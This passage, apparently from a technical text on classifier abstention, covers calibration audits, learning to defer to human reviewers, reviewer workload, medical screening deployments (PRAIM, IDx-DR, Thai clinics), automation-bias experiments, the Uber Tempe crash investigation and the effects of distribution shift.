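| Income above $50,000 | Married, in a professional job | 76.3% | 76.3% | 9 points |
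| Age from a photograph | White men | 61.7% | 61.8% | 33 points |

An auditor who checks only accuracy would find nothing, but a calibration check can reveal the method. For the loans, the model is 94% accurate at 60% confidence, so the calibration error should be about 34 points. The measured error is only 11 points, probably because the same confidence range also contains applicants about whom the model is really unsure. A small group can therefore be partly hidden among these applicants, and an auditor who tolerates errors of up to 15 points would miss it.

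The company could also cheat by giving the auditor false confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues prevent this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the company prove the scores come from its actual model without revealing the model. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model but 333 seconds per photograph for the age model, so a thousand photographs would take almost four days.

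If the auditor's test cases include few people from the targeted group, the audit largely misses the calibration error. Models can be badly calibrated by accident, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of bad intent.

A calibration audit also checks only the confidence score. A lender with a well-calibrated model can still send applicants the model is uncertain about through a review so slow and demanding that many give up. An auditor would have to track what happens to applicants after the model abstains to detect this.

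## Handing undetermined cases to people

When a classifier abstains, many systems pass the case to a person. This helps only if the person is more likely than the classifier to be right and has time to look at the case.

### When to hand over a case

A threshold on the classifier's confidence ignores how well the person would do. Learning to defer is a group of methods that compare the two. As in Chow's rule, the classifier's label for input $x$ is wrong with probability $1 - p_{\max}(x)$, where $p_{\max}(x)$ is the highest class probability. If the person labels $x$ correctly with probability $\alpha(x)$, handing the case over gives a wrong label with probability $1 - \alpha(x)$. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that the system makes the fewest errors if it hands over when

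$$\alpha(x) > p_{\max}(x).$$

If several people are available, the system hands the case to the one with the highest $\alpha(x)$. Chow's rule is the special case in which the person is right with probability $1-d$ on every input.

The table compares the rule with a confidence threshold of 0.8 on four invented scans.

| Scan | Classifier's top probability | Person's chance of being right | Who decides, by threshold | Who decides, by comparison |
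|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | classifier | classifier |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | person | classifier |
| C | 0.85 | 0.97 | classifier | person |
| D | 0.60 | 0.90 | person | person |

Both methods give the person two scans. Across the four scans, the expected number of errors is 0.70 with the threshold and 0.48 with the comparison, because the person is good at scans like C and bad at scans like B. Scan B still has a 30% chance of a wrong label. If that is too high, the system needs another option, such as repeating the scan.

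To estimate $\alpha(x)$, designers need records of what the person decided on similar cases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains a network with an extra "defer" output and rewards that output on training cases the person labelled correctly.

The person's accuracy can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) replaces $\alpha(x)$ with a time-dependent $\alpha_t(x)$. If the person's chance of being right on scan D falls from 0.90 to 0.55 by the end of a night shift, the classifier should keep the scan. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) makes the person's accuracy depend on how much work they have already done, and sets a minimum and maximum workload.

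### Reviewer capacity

Suppose $N$ cases arrive per hour, the classifier abstains on a share $a$ of them, and each of $R$ reviewers can handle $s$ cases per hour. The reviewers can keep up only if

$$N a < R s.$$

If a classifier receives 600 cases an hour and abstains on 5% of them, 30 cases an hour need review. Three reviewers who each take four minutes per case can handle 45 an hour. If a distribution shift doubles the abstention rate, 60 cases an hour need review and the backlog grows by 15 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 120 cases are waiting, and a new case waits 2 hours and 40 minutes for review.

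Delays grow well before the reviewers reach their limit. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and review times, a case sent to a single reviewer takes an average of $1/(s - \lambda)$ hours, including the wait, where $\lambda$ is the number of cases arriving per hour and $s$ is the number the reviewer can handle per hour. If the reviewer can handle 15 cases an hour, the average is about 7 minutes when 6 arrive per hour and 20 minutes when 12 do, so doubling the load triples the delay.

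A company that cannot add reviewers has to choose which cases they see. If the probabilities are accurate, it should choose the cases with the largest gain, $\alpha(x) - p_{\max}(x)$. In the table, the gain is 0.30 for scan D and 0.12 for scan C, so a reviewer with time for only one should get D. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for handing over a case depends on how busy the reviewers are. The paper's system learns during use when to hand over a case. It learns from human answers, which arrive late and only for the cases it handed over.

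A fixed quota is risky during a distribution shift. If the system always hands over the 5% of cases with the largest estimated gain, the reviewers' workload stays constant as the classifier gets worse, so there is no growing queue to alert anyone. The extra errors are among the labels the system accepts.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used a limit of this kind for wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Their classifier decides whether an image contains an animal, and defers when its score falls between two thresholds. They chose thresholds that deferred 1% of images, and estimated that people would spend at most 3 hours a month on review instead of 302. The 302 hours assume ten seconds for each of 109,000 images, but the same estimate assumes one second for easy images. At that rate for the easy ones, reviewing everything would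 take about 33 hours, so the saving is about 30 hours a month, not 300.

### Breast screening in Germany

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. If either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of an AI system at 12 sites. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023.

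The AI system marks scans it is confident are normal and flags those it finds highly suspicious. It gives no prediction on the rest.

| AI output | Share of scans | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 56.7% | 16 seconds |
| No prediction | about 42% | 30 seconds |
| Suspicious | 1.5% | 99 seconds |

The radiologists see the "normal" tag in their worklist before they open the scan. The suspicious flag appears only after the radiologist has judged the scan unsuspicious, so it cannot influence that first judgement. It then shows the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again.

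In the AI group, where at least one of the two radiologists used the system, the flag appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists changed their assessment for 1,077 of them, 204 of whom had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the system had tagged as normal.

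After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 5.7, an increase of 17.6% with a 95% confidence interval of 5.7% to 30.8%. Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Much of the increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, so some of the extra diagnoses may not have helped the women.

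The adjustment matters because radiologists chose which software to use for each scan. Some used the AI software to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult scans. This left more cancers in the control group than random assignment would have. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the tag and for which radiologists read the scan, and several checks gave similar results. A randomised trial would still be stronger evidence. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the system.

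Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the scans tagged normal. The number of readings would fall by 56.7%, and the detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group. Reading time would fall by less, about 43%, because those scans took 39 seconds to read on average, compared with 67 seconds for the others. The calculation also can't include cancers that both the AI system and the radiologists missed, which later screening rounds may reveal.

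The workload was close to the plan. The company had set the thresholds on earlier German data to tag about 60% of scans as normal and flag 1.5%. Thresholds set this way do not always work elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when a Google system ran at 12 British sites, its threshold had to be recalibrated because of a distribution shift.

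### Eye screening and "insufficient quality"

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. IDx-DR checks photographs of the eye for this damage. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US regulator authorised in any field of medicine. It gives one of three results: more than mild disease detected, more than mild disease not detected, or insufficient image quality.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system at ten US primary-care sites. The operators had never photographed eyes before and had four hours of training. If the system rejected the photographs, the operator could try again, up to a limit of three attempts. If all three failed, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and had up to three more attempts. Almost a quarter of patients needed the drops. Of the 852 patients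 with a reference diagnosis, 33 got no result from the system.

*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) describes using the same system without eye drops at a German diabetes hospital. Of 1,716 patients, 133 had no photographs or an incomplete set, and the system rejected the photographs of another 438.

Whether these missing results are dangerous depends on what happens to the patient next. The table shows the share of patients with more than mild disease whom screening finds under different rules, calculated from the counts in the two studies.

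| | US trial | German hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without a result | 4% | 33% |
| Share of those patients with more than mild disease | 30% | 23% |
| Disease found, counting only patients with a result | 87% | 90% |
| Disease found, if patients without a result go home | 83% | 53% |
| Disease found, if patients without a result see a specialist | 88% | 94% |

With referral as the default, the German system would miss 18 of 313 patients with more than mild disease. It would send 900 patients to a specialist, 571 of them only because they had no result. That is still 47.5% fewer examinations than if everyone saw a specialist.

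The German study also tested RetCAD, which gives a severity score even for photographs it flags as poor. With a low referral threshold, it sent 766 patients to a specialist and missed two severe cases, the same number as IDx-DR. Withholding the result was therefore not clearly better than giving an uncertain score and referring cautiously. However, the researchers chose RetCAD's threshold using the same patients, so it would probably perform worse on new ones.

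Rejections were more common among older patients and those with narrow pupils. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, studied 875 patients at the same hospital over part of the same period. Patients with a result were 46 years old on average, and those whose photographs the system rejected were 61. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm got a result. As a medical student learned to take the photographs, the share of the student's images that were rejected fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth. The hospital did not allow retakes after a rejection, which probably explains part of the difference from the US trial.

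A quality check can also reject too few images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* studied screening in an Indian health centre. Human graders could not assess 50 of 686 eyes, and 21 of those 50 had cataracts, but the AI system rejected only four eyes. By contrast, *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such projects, describes one in which the system rejected 36% of images and the ophthalmologist 16%.

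### Google's system in Thai clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used Google's AI system for retinal screening. Before the clinics had the system, nurses emailed photographs to a specialist and usually waited one to two weeks for an answer. The system was meant to give a result while the patient waited.

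According to MIT Technology Review's 2020 report on the study, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its designers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones, but nurses often took the photographs in bad light while screening dozens of patients an hour. Patients whose images it rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking photographs, and some thought the rejected ones showed healthy eyes.

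The default was cautious, but it relied on scarce specialists. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and aimed to screen 60% of them, or 2.7 million people, each year. If a fifth of those 2.7 million had needed a specialist because of a rejected image, each specialist would have had 2,700 extra patients a year, or about 11 every working day.

In a larger Thai study between 2018 and 2020, regional specialists checked every image as a safety measure. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that 31.5% of the 7,651 patients were referred for eye disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. Checking every image makes the classifier's errors less dangerous, but it saves the specialists little work.

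Consumer heart-rhythm monitors can also give an "inconclusive" result. The user, who usually has no medical training, then has to decide whether to repeat the recording or see a doctor.

### What to tell the reviewer

Designers often estimate the accuracy of a combined human-classifier system from old records of people working alone, which assumes that people judge a deferred case as they would any other. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with 198 people recruited online. Each person judged 80 wildlife images that the classifier had deferred, chosen so that the classifier was right on exactly half of them.

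Each person saw 20 images with each kind of message. The table gives the share they judged correctly. The two approximate figures follow from the averages in the paper.

| Message about the AI | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, with its prediction | about 59% |

Telling people that the AI had deferred improved their accuracy, perhaps because they expected a hard image and looked more carefully. Showing them the prediction reduced their accuracy overall. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points. Images that were difficult for the classifier tended to be difficult for people too. Most people would have answered correctly anyway on the images that the classifier got right, so correct predictions could improve accuracy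 less than wrong ones could reduce it.

These results also show why $\alpha(x)$ has to be estimated from deferred cases. Individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of the project's images overall. In the two conditions where Bondi and colleagues' participants saw no prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images that the classifier got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. The classifier was right on 57.7% of all deferred images. With that mix, the participants would have been right about 60% of the time, only two points better than the classifier. Experienced volunteers might do better, but the 96.1% figure greatly overstates the accuracy to expect from human review of deferred images.

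Bondi and colleagues doubted that their specific results would hold for other tasks, and a later medical experiment supports that caution. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients described in an online survey. The patients had severe breathing problems, which could come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. An AI system gave a separate prediction for each disease.

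Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For the six patients treated with AI, the researchers randomly divided the clinicians into two groups. One group saw every prediction, while for the other the system withheld all its wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the diseases for which the system would have withheld its prediction.

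| | No AI | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought needless treatment back to its original level, but the share of missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw those predictions. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not. They may also have concentrated on the diseases that did have a prediction, which could not happen in Bondi and colleagues' task because it had only one question per image.

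In the comparison with no AI, those three patients always came first, so tiredness or haste could explain some of the later errors. The comparison between the two AI groups does not have this problem, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. Jabbour and colleagues also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system can only estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would show clinicians some of the wrong ones.

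When the system withheld predictions, the rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used AI tools before and by 13 points among those who had not. Training may help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, and the study was too small to separate these effects.

The best information to give may depend on the reviewer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a system that chooses both the reviewer and the extra information to show them, because the same information can correct one reviewer's mistake but add little to another's judgement.

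### Whether abstention uses people's time well

The main argument for abstention is that people's time is limited and most cases are easy. PRAIM supports this. Its radiologists spent less time on scans tagged normal and more on the others, and the AI group had a higher detection rate without more recalls. At the German diabetes hospital, specialists could have skipped almost half of their examinations even if they saw every patient who got no result.

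The main objection is that the remaining work is harder and often goes to people who have no more time than before. If radiologists stopped reading the scans tagged normal, their average reading time would rise from about 51 to 67 seconds per scan. A hospital that planned staffing from the old average would give radiologists about a quarter too little time. In Thailand, nurses who were already screening dozens of patients an hour took on the extra work, and patients had to travel.

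Radiologists who read only the harder scans would find cancers more often, which might help them stay alert. In the AI group, the scans not tagged normal contained about 16 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6 per 1,000 overall. But the radiologists would also see far fewer normal scans, and they need to know what normal variation looks like to avoid false alarms.

None of these studies measured whether reviewers lose skill over months or years. The medical student at the German hospital offers a small hint of skill loss, but in taking photographs rather than reviewing cases. After a 196-day break, the share of photographs rejected rose from zero to 18.8%. Some nurses in Thailand, however, hoped to use the AI system's results to improve their own assessments.

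The evidence that deferral saves time is therefore stronger than the evidence that people handle the deferred cases well. A designer can measure how well reviewers handle them by adding cases with known answers to the queue, including some easy ones, without identifying them as tests. This gives an estimate of $\alpha(x)$ under real working conditions and keeps reviewers in practice with ordinary cases. It also adds to their workload. If 30 cases an hour need review, adding one test case for every ten raises the load to 33.

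## How an unknown class, changing labels and a delay combined in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her as a pedestrian and did not brake for her. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs those seconds from the car's data.

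### Three rules in the driving system

ATG's system labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) and a goal that depended on the label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to drive along that lane.

Three of the system's rules mattered in the crash:

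- An object labelled "other" had no goal, because the system could not know where an unknown object was heading. The system treated it as static, and as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.
- When an object's label changed, the system stopped using its tracking history.
- When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. In that time it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. ATG told investigators that it wanted to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms.

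### From first detection to the emergency

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | other | static |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | several changes between vehicle and other | static after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
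| 2.6 | 72 km/h | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | bicycle | in the car's lane; suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | bicycle | in the car's lane; suppression ends |

The car lost a little speed near the end because it was slowing for a planned right turn.

Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, the system always predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's lane. After each change of label, it had only one position for her and could not calculate her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car, as a vehicle or a cyclist normally would.

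She was in fact walking across that lane, which is 4.1 metres wide. She had just entered it 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane 2.4 seconds later, so she was crossing at roughly 1.7 metres per second. The system could have worked this out from her earlier positions, but it discarded them each time it relabelled her.

Even if the system had kept the object's history, it might not have predicted the crossing. At 3.9 seconds before impact it had 0.3 seconds of history under the label "vehicle", and it still predicted a path along the lane. The NTSB does not explain how much weight the system would have given a longer history relative to the goal it assigned to the object. The correct label might not have been enough either, because the system assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing elsewhere from a pedestrian's measured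 speed, but only if it kept the label "pedestrian" from one observation to the next.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system assumed Herzberg was static, so it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds that plan was no longer possible, and the system recognised an emergency only then.

### Why the system planned only a gradual slowdown

ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of more than 5 m/s³.

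When suppression began, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. By the stopping-distance formula used for the rover, it had to decelerate at 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. That was above ATG's limit but slightly below the 9.0 m/s² that the police calculated the car could achieve on that road. One second later, the car was about 3.5 metres away and would have needed to decelerate at about 46 m/s², five times what its brakes could do.

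The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, describes the system's two options after suppression. The system would brake as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In the Tempe crash, it planned a gradual slowdown because it was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The data do not show whether the slowdown had started when the operator took the steering wheel, 0.02 seconds before the impact.

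These rules left little chance of hard braking in any emergency. Suppression began only if avoiding the collision already required more than the limits allowed. If the object stayed in the way and the car kept its speed, the collision was even harder to avoid a second later. The system could therefore brake hard after suppression only if the danger had eased during that second.

The jerk limit of 5 m/s³ also meant that the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained when the system recognised the emergency. If the car had started braking at once within both limits, it would still have reached the point of impact at about 56 km/h, compared with the actual 63 km/h. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that ATG adopted later, its speed there would have been about 37 km/h. These estimates assume that the brakes respond instantly.

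### The operator and the probable cause

ATG relied on the operator to act during the suppression period, but no alert sounded when it began. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. It determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

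The NTSB also listed three failures by ATG as contributing factors and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. ATG had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. For example, ATG rarely reviewed the videos from the cameras pointed at its operators, and about five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing sufficiently.

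The rules for labels and braking are not part of the probable cause, but they appear in the findings. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are common. It objected mainly to combining the suppression with the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable, and found that this combination had increased the risk of testing on public roads. *Learning from the failure of autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2021) analysed the published investigation reports and found five areas of risk: technological, structural, organisational, epistemic and cultural.

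### Changes after the crash

ATG stopped road tests the next day and resumed them in December 2018 with a revised system:

- The system kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed.
- It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency.
- It braked hard even if that would only reduce the severity of a crash.

ATG also put a second operator back in each car and used a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

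In ATG's simulation of the crash, a version of the software from September 2018 labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, and the car did not hit her. That version included all the technical changes above and others, so we cannot tell from the simulation which of them mattered. ATG's engineers also had more reason to study this crash than any other, so the result may not carry over to other situations.

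Another change was to leave the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking switched on. ATG had disabled them during self-driving because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo simulated its system with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

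In Volvo's simulation, the emergency brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than ATG's system had recognised the emergency. In the 17 successful cases, the car slowed enough for Herzberg to walk out of its path. Braking can therefore prevent a collision even if the car cannot stop in time, which is another reason not to withhold it when a crash seems unavoidable. The NTSB concludes more cautiously that the standard Volvo system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

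### What an unknown label should imply

The label "other" was a form of abstention, but the system then made a definite and incorrect prediction that the object would not move. A car can estimate an object's speed from repeated measurements of its position without knowing what the object is. A more cautious default is to assume that an unknown object will keep moving as it has so far, and to leave extra room in case it doesn't.

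Aurora, a self-driving company that announced its purchase of ATG in December 2020, describes such a design. According to Aurora (2021), its system tracks objects it does not recognise, predicts their paths without a label and approaches them cautiously.

Such caution can cause needless braking, because many unknown objects are harmless. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) describes a score for how important it is to avoid an object, based on its size, likely material and motion. With this score, a truck should drive over a plastic bag but not a cinder block. Near El Paso, the system steered around a charred trailer, a kind of object absent from its training data. But the score comes from another learned model and could rate a dangerous object as harmless. Aurora gives no error rates for it.

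### What should survive a change of label

Hysteresis on the label alone would not have solved the problem in Tempe. A lock like the one in Edge-TSR, the traffic-sign reader, would have reduced the number of label changes, but it could only have locked a wrong label because the system never output "pedestrian". The system would have kept predicting a path along the left lane if the locked label was "vehicle", and kept treating Herzberg as static if it was "other".

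The pedestrian's measured positions were more useful than any of her labels, because they stayed valid however she was classified. A tracker can therefore keep an object's positions and speed when its label changes, and replace only the goal assigned under the old label. ATG's revised system works roughly this way.

A system can also go wrong by relying on its memory of something its sensors can no longer see, as with Apollo's saved green light. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 16 km/h. Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* explains that the car had seen the front section of the bus before the rear section hid it. The recall report filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, adds that in such cases the software could assume that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow. The bus was stopping,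 and the car braked too late. The rear section was in plain view, so the software should have given that section's measured speed more weight than a guess about the front.

### Whether there is time to confirm

A car can afford to wait for confirmation only while it still has room to brake. At distance $d$ and speed $v$, with braking at $a$, the longest delay that still lets the car stop is

$$\tau = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}.$$

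The first term is the time to impact at constant speed, and the second is the part of that time needed for braking. At 72 km/h and 7 m/s², the second term is 1.4 seconds, so a one-second delay is safe only if the system recognises the hazard at least 2.4 seconds before impact. ATG's original jerk limit would add roughly 0.7 seconds to that. In Tempe, $\tau$ was about −0.2 seconds when suppression began, so there was no time to wait.

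A designer could calculate $\tau$ continuously and shorten the confirmation period as $\tau$ falls. The car could also brake while it checks. One second at 3 m/s² lowers the speed by 11 km/h, and if the alarm is false, the passengers have felt only moderate braking.

Removing the delay altogether may bring back the false alarms it was meant to prevent. ATG reported no increase in needless hard braking after it dropped suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car can stop from 40 km/h in less than a third of the distance it needs from 72 km/h, so it has more time to check a doubtful object before it must brake hard. The result is weak evidence about false alarms at the speed of the Tempe crash.

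## What distribution shift does to abstention

The Tempe car encountered a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, a case its designers had not provided for. Most changes that classifiers encounter are less dramatic, such as fog, a new scanner or another hospital's slides. These changes usually lead to more mistakes, and abstention limits the harm only if the confidence scores still show which predictions are likely to be wrong.

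### A wrong threshold and a wrong order

In a threshold failure, correct answers still tend to score higher than wrong ones, but the old threshold no longer separates them well, and a new threshold fixes the problem. In a ranking failure, wrong answers score as high as correct ones, so no threshold helps.

The first table shows a threshold failing, using invented scores for eight images in clear air and in fog. The system accepts scores of at least 0.80.

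| Image | Score in clear air | Label | Score in fog | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | right | 0.97 | right |
| B | 0.95 | right | 0.94 | right |
| C | 0.92 | right | 0.91 | right |
| D | 0.90 | right | 0.88 | right |
| E | 0.86 | right | 0.85 | wrong |
| F | 0.83 | right | 0.82 | wrong |
| G | 0.62 | wrong | 0.60 | wrong |
| H | 0.55 | wrong | 0.52 | wrong |

The system accepts images A to F in both conditions, but selective risk rises from zero to 33%. The correct labels still all have higher confidence than the wrong ones, so raising the threshold to 0.87 leaves four labels, all correct.

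The second table shows a ranking failure. The fog scores are the same and half of the labels are still right, but the right and wrong labels alternate.

| Image | Score in fog | Label | Selective risk if this is the last image accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | wrong | 100% |
| B | 0.94 | right | 50% |
| C | 0.91 | wrong | 67% |
| D | 0.88 | right | 50% |
| E | 0.85 | wrong | 60% |
| F | 0.82 | right | 50% |
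| G | 0.60 | wrong | 57% |
| H | 0.52 | right | 50% |

Here no threshold brings the risk below 50%, which is the error rate without any abstention.

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact condition under which a higher threshold helps. Let $A(t)$ be the selective accuracy at threshold $t$ and $\phi(t)$ the coverage. Raising the threshold from $t_1$ to $t_2$ removes a band of inputs, on which the classifier has accuracy $B$. Then

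$$A(t_1) = \frac{\phi(t_2)}{\phi(t_1)}\,A(t_2) + \left(1 - \frac{\phi(t_2)}{\phi(t_1)}\right) B.$$

Raising the threshold increases accuracy exactly when the classifier is less accurate on the inputs removed than on those kept, because the earlier accuracy is an average over both groups. In the second table, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removes D, E and F, two of which are right, and keeps A, B and C, one of which is right, so accuracy falls from 50% to 33%. A designer who has labelled cases from the new conditions can check for this by grouping the cases into score bands and comparing the accuracy of each band.

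A threshold failure can also make a system too cautious. If all the confidence scores fall but their ranking stays the same, the system withholds labels that it could safely give.

### Video questions with missing frames

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested what happens when a model gets less evidence. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and stated its confidence in each answer. It saw 15 to 18 frames of each video in one run and six in the other. The system accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.71.

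With fewer frames, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, but selective risk barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.3%. The old threshold therefore still controlled the error rate, though the model abstained more often.

Ortiz nevertheless concludes that confidence does not reflect the available evidence, because the number of frames fell by about two thirds and confidence by only a few per cent. But confidence need not fall in proportion to the number of frames, since six frames are often enough to answer the question. Accuracy on all answered questions fell by 3.8 points, from 76.4% to 72.6%, and average stated confidence fell by 3.2 points. The threshold would catch even the paper's example of overconfidence, a wrong answer about two dogs that the model gave after seeing six frames, because its confidence of 0.70 was just too low for the system to accept.

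The evidence against the model's internal probabilities is stronger. In a separate test, Ortiz asked the model for a single-letter answer and used the probability it assigned to that letter as the measure of confidence. When all six frames came from the first half of the video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

The stable overall risk also hides differences between types of question. These counts follow from the paper's percentages at the 0.71 threshold, with 100 questions of each type.

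| Type of question | 15–18 frames: accepted / wrong | 6 frames: accepted / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Why or how something happened | 57 / 3 | 40 / 1 |
| Order of events | 53 / 9 | 40 / 3 |
| What the video shows | 81 / 6 | 81 / 11 |

On questions about what the video shows, the system accepted as many answers as before but made 11 errors instead of 6. That difference could be chance, and the study covers one model and one set of questions. But it shows how the overall error rate at a threshold can stay the same while errors rise in one group of cases.

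### Corrupted images and another hospital's slides

Rabanser and Papernot tested abstention on two kinds of shifted images. The first came from CIFAR-10C, which contains copies of the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 15 types of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. They also trained a cancer detector on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested it on slides from another.

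In both tests, the accuracy-coverage curve moved further below the perfect-ordering bound, and on the photographs the gap grew as the damage became more severe. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs, and that a deployed system also needs a better ranking or a way to detect shift.

A wider gap does not prove that the order got worse, however, because the gap also depends on accuracy. If a classifier with accuracy $a$ ranks its inputs at random, its selective accuracy is $a$ at every coverage, and its average gap is

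$$\int_0^a (1-a)\,dc + \int_a^1 \left(\frac{a}{c} - a\right) dc = -a \ln a.$$

For a random ranking of inputs, the gap between the area under the risk-coverage curve and that of a perfect ranking is 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.35 at 50%. Dividing the classifier's measured gap by this value gives a fairer measure of its ranking, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random.

### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

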